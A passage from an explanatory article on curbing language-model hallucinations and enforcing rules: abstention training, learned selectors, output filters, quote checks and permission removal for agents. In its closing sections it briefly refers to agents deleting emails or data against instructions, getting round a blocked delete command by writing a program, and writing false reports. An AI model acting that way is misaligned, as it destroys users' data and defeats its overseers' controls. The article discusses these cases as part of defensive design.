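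They ran 800 training runs on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned one. The runs came in pairs with identical settings. In one run of each pair, HypoTermInstruct replaced about 13% of the ordinary training examples. The table shows the median change, in percentage points:

| Model | Handling invented terms | Accuracy of biographies | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
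|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +25.0 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The same data had a large effect on Gemma and almost none on Llama. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that training could add the new behaviour to Gemma mainly at one kind of component, but had to change many parts of Llama at once. The safety losses were statistically significant only in the base models. On questions about real terms, all four models produced slightly more answers claiming a lack of information but fewer that ignored the terms, so they gave more substantive answers overall.

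Inventing terms provides unlimited examples of ignorance, but of the easiest kind, because a model can decline on the grounds that it has never seen the name. Many hallucinations concern a missing detail about someone the model recognises, and Lindsey and colleagues found that this familiarity can suppress the tendency to decline. The biographies test this harder case, and there the gains were below one point. In one example, models trained with and without HypoTermInstruct both wrongly called the singer Liam Payne an actor. The model trained without it then invented an acting career, while the other stopped. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel see this as a sign of a general skill, but they chose the example from the pair of runs with the largest difference.

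#### Learning when to answer

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training a model to abstain with training a separate judge of its answers. They used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions, and stated the confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t, and an abstention 0. They trained the model by reinforcement learning at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%.

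The separate judge, which they call a selector, is a copy of the model with a small trained add-on. It was trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each labeled right or wrong, to predict whether an answer is correct. Software then recalibrates the prediction and applies the threshold. Moon's external method worked the same way but used P(True) without the additional training. Terven and colleagues also tested that simpler version.

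The table averages results across the two test thresholds. The middle columns give the number of right and wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, and the last two give average scores, with NQ-Open as a second set of questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 45.3 | 34.1 | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 21.5 | 6.1 | +0.009 | −0.023 |
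| Recalibrated P(True) | 15.6 | 4.6 | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | +0.042 | −0.012 |

Compared with the prompt alone, the selector gave about 19 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The comparison with P(True) is better evidence of improved judgement, because the selector gave 11 more right answers than P(True) without giving more wrong ones. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the selector answered from about 41% to 21%.

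Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% barely changed how often the reinforcement learning versions answered. The share of questions answered fell by about 2 percentage points in the best version, and by as much in a version whose reward during training had ignored the stated threshold.

The way the training computes its signal suggests one possible reason. For each question, the model produces several responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If every response is an answer, t cancels:

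(cᵢ − t) − average of (cⱼ − t) = cᵢ − average of cⱼ

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model learns which answers are better, but it gets a signal about the penalty for answering at that threshold only when at least one response in the group is an abstention. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this caused the weak results. Their reinforcement learning runs also used about a quarter as many questions as the selector did, and the outcomes varied considerably between runs.

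On NQ-Open, every method scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Moon's external threshold failed in a similar way on unfamiliar questions. The low NQ-Open scores were partly due to the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A human reviewer audited 150 responses and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting them brought the selector's NQ-Open score close to 0 but did not show that it was better than always abstaining.

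### Checks outside the model

An output filter checks a finished answer before anyone sees it. Anthropic recommends one for minor cases, such as when Claude occasionally opens with a phrase like "Here is the summary" despite an instruction not to. The developer's software can then delete the phrase. For other word bans, the software can discard the answer and request a new one. If each attempt independently has probability p of breaking the ban, getting a clean answer takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. Rana's formula gives a 39% violation rate for a high-pressure word, which means about 1.6 attempts on average and about a 0.9% chance that five attempts in a row all fail.

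Software that discards any answer breaking the prohibition can guarantee compliance because it returns nothing if every attempt fails. Discarding a whole answer takes more computing than masking a token, but it lets the model start again with a different sentence. If a mask blocks "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the model still has to continue from those words, whereas a fresh attempt could begin with "The city on the Seine".

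A filter can guarantee that a word is absent, but not that every claim is true, because it checks only the text. The earlier email about a signed contract, for example, would read the same whether or not it was true.

To do better, the filter needs evidence, such as the sender's calendar or a set of documents. Even then, it checks only whether the evidence supports a statement, and the evidence can be wrong or out of date. The filter also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are false, and the filter blocks 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It releases 855 true statements and 10 false ones. The share of false statements falls from 10% to about 1.2%, but the filter also blocks 45 true ones. If the filter is a language model, a developer needs to measure these error rates, since GPT-4o passed about three times as many answers as it should have in Harada and colleagues'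 test of ten rules.

When a model quotes its sources before answering, as Anthropic recommends for long documents, ordinary software can check whether each quotation appears word for word in the document. This check catches invented quotations, but it doesn't establish that the model's conclusion follows from the quoted text.

### Removing permissions

A developer can enforce a ban on an action by removing the agent's ability to perform it. Coding agents need this more than chatbots do. Anthropic's *Best practices* explains that Claude Code, for instance, can run commands and change files while its user is away. One of Anthropic's sample prompts tells a model not to change files "unless clearly instructed to make changes". This is similar to the instruction Summer Yue gave OpenClaw and can fail in the same ways. With permission to read emails but not delete them, OpenClaw could still have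 suggested which ones to remove, and losing the instruction would have done no harm.

A restriction has to cover every way of performing the prohibited action. Like banning a word, blocking a particular delete command leaves alternatives open, because an agent that can run programs could write one that deletes the same files. It is safer to withhold access to the files or the database itself, as Replit did with its separate databases. Even then, the protection depends on someone setting the permissions correctly.

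Withholding access also blocks legitimate uses of an action. An agent that can't delete emails can't finish clearing an inbox, so a person has to delete them or approve each batch. Approval keeps the agent useful but makes safety depend on whether the person reads each batch before agreeing. Permissions work best when a developer can separate the forbidden action from the useful ones. They do little to prevent false statements, because an agent needs the same access to write a true report as a false one.
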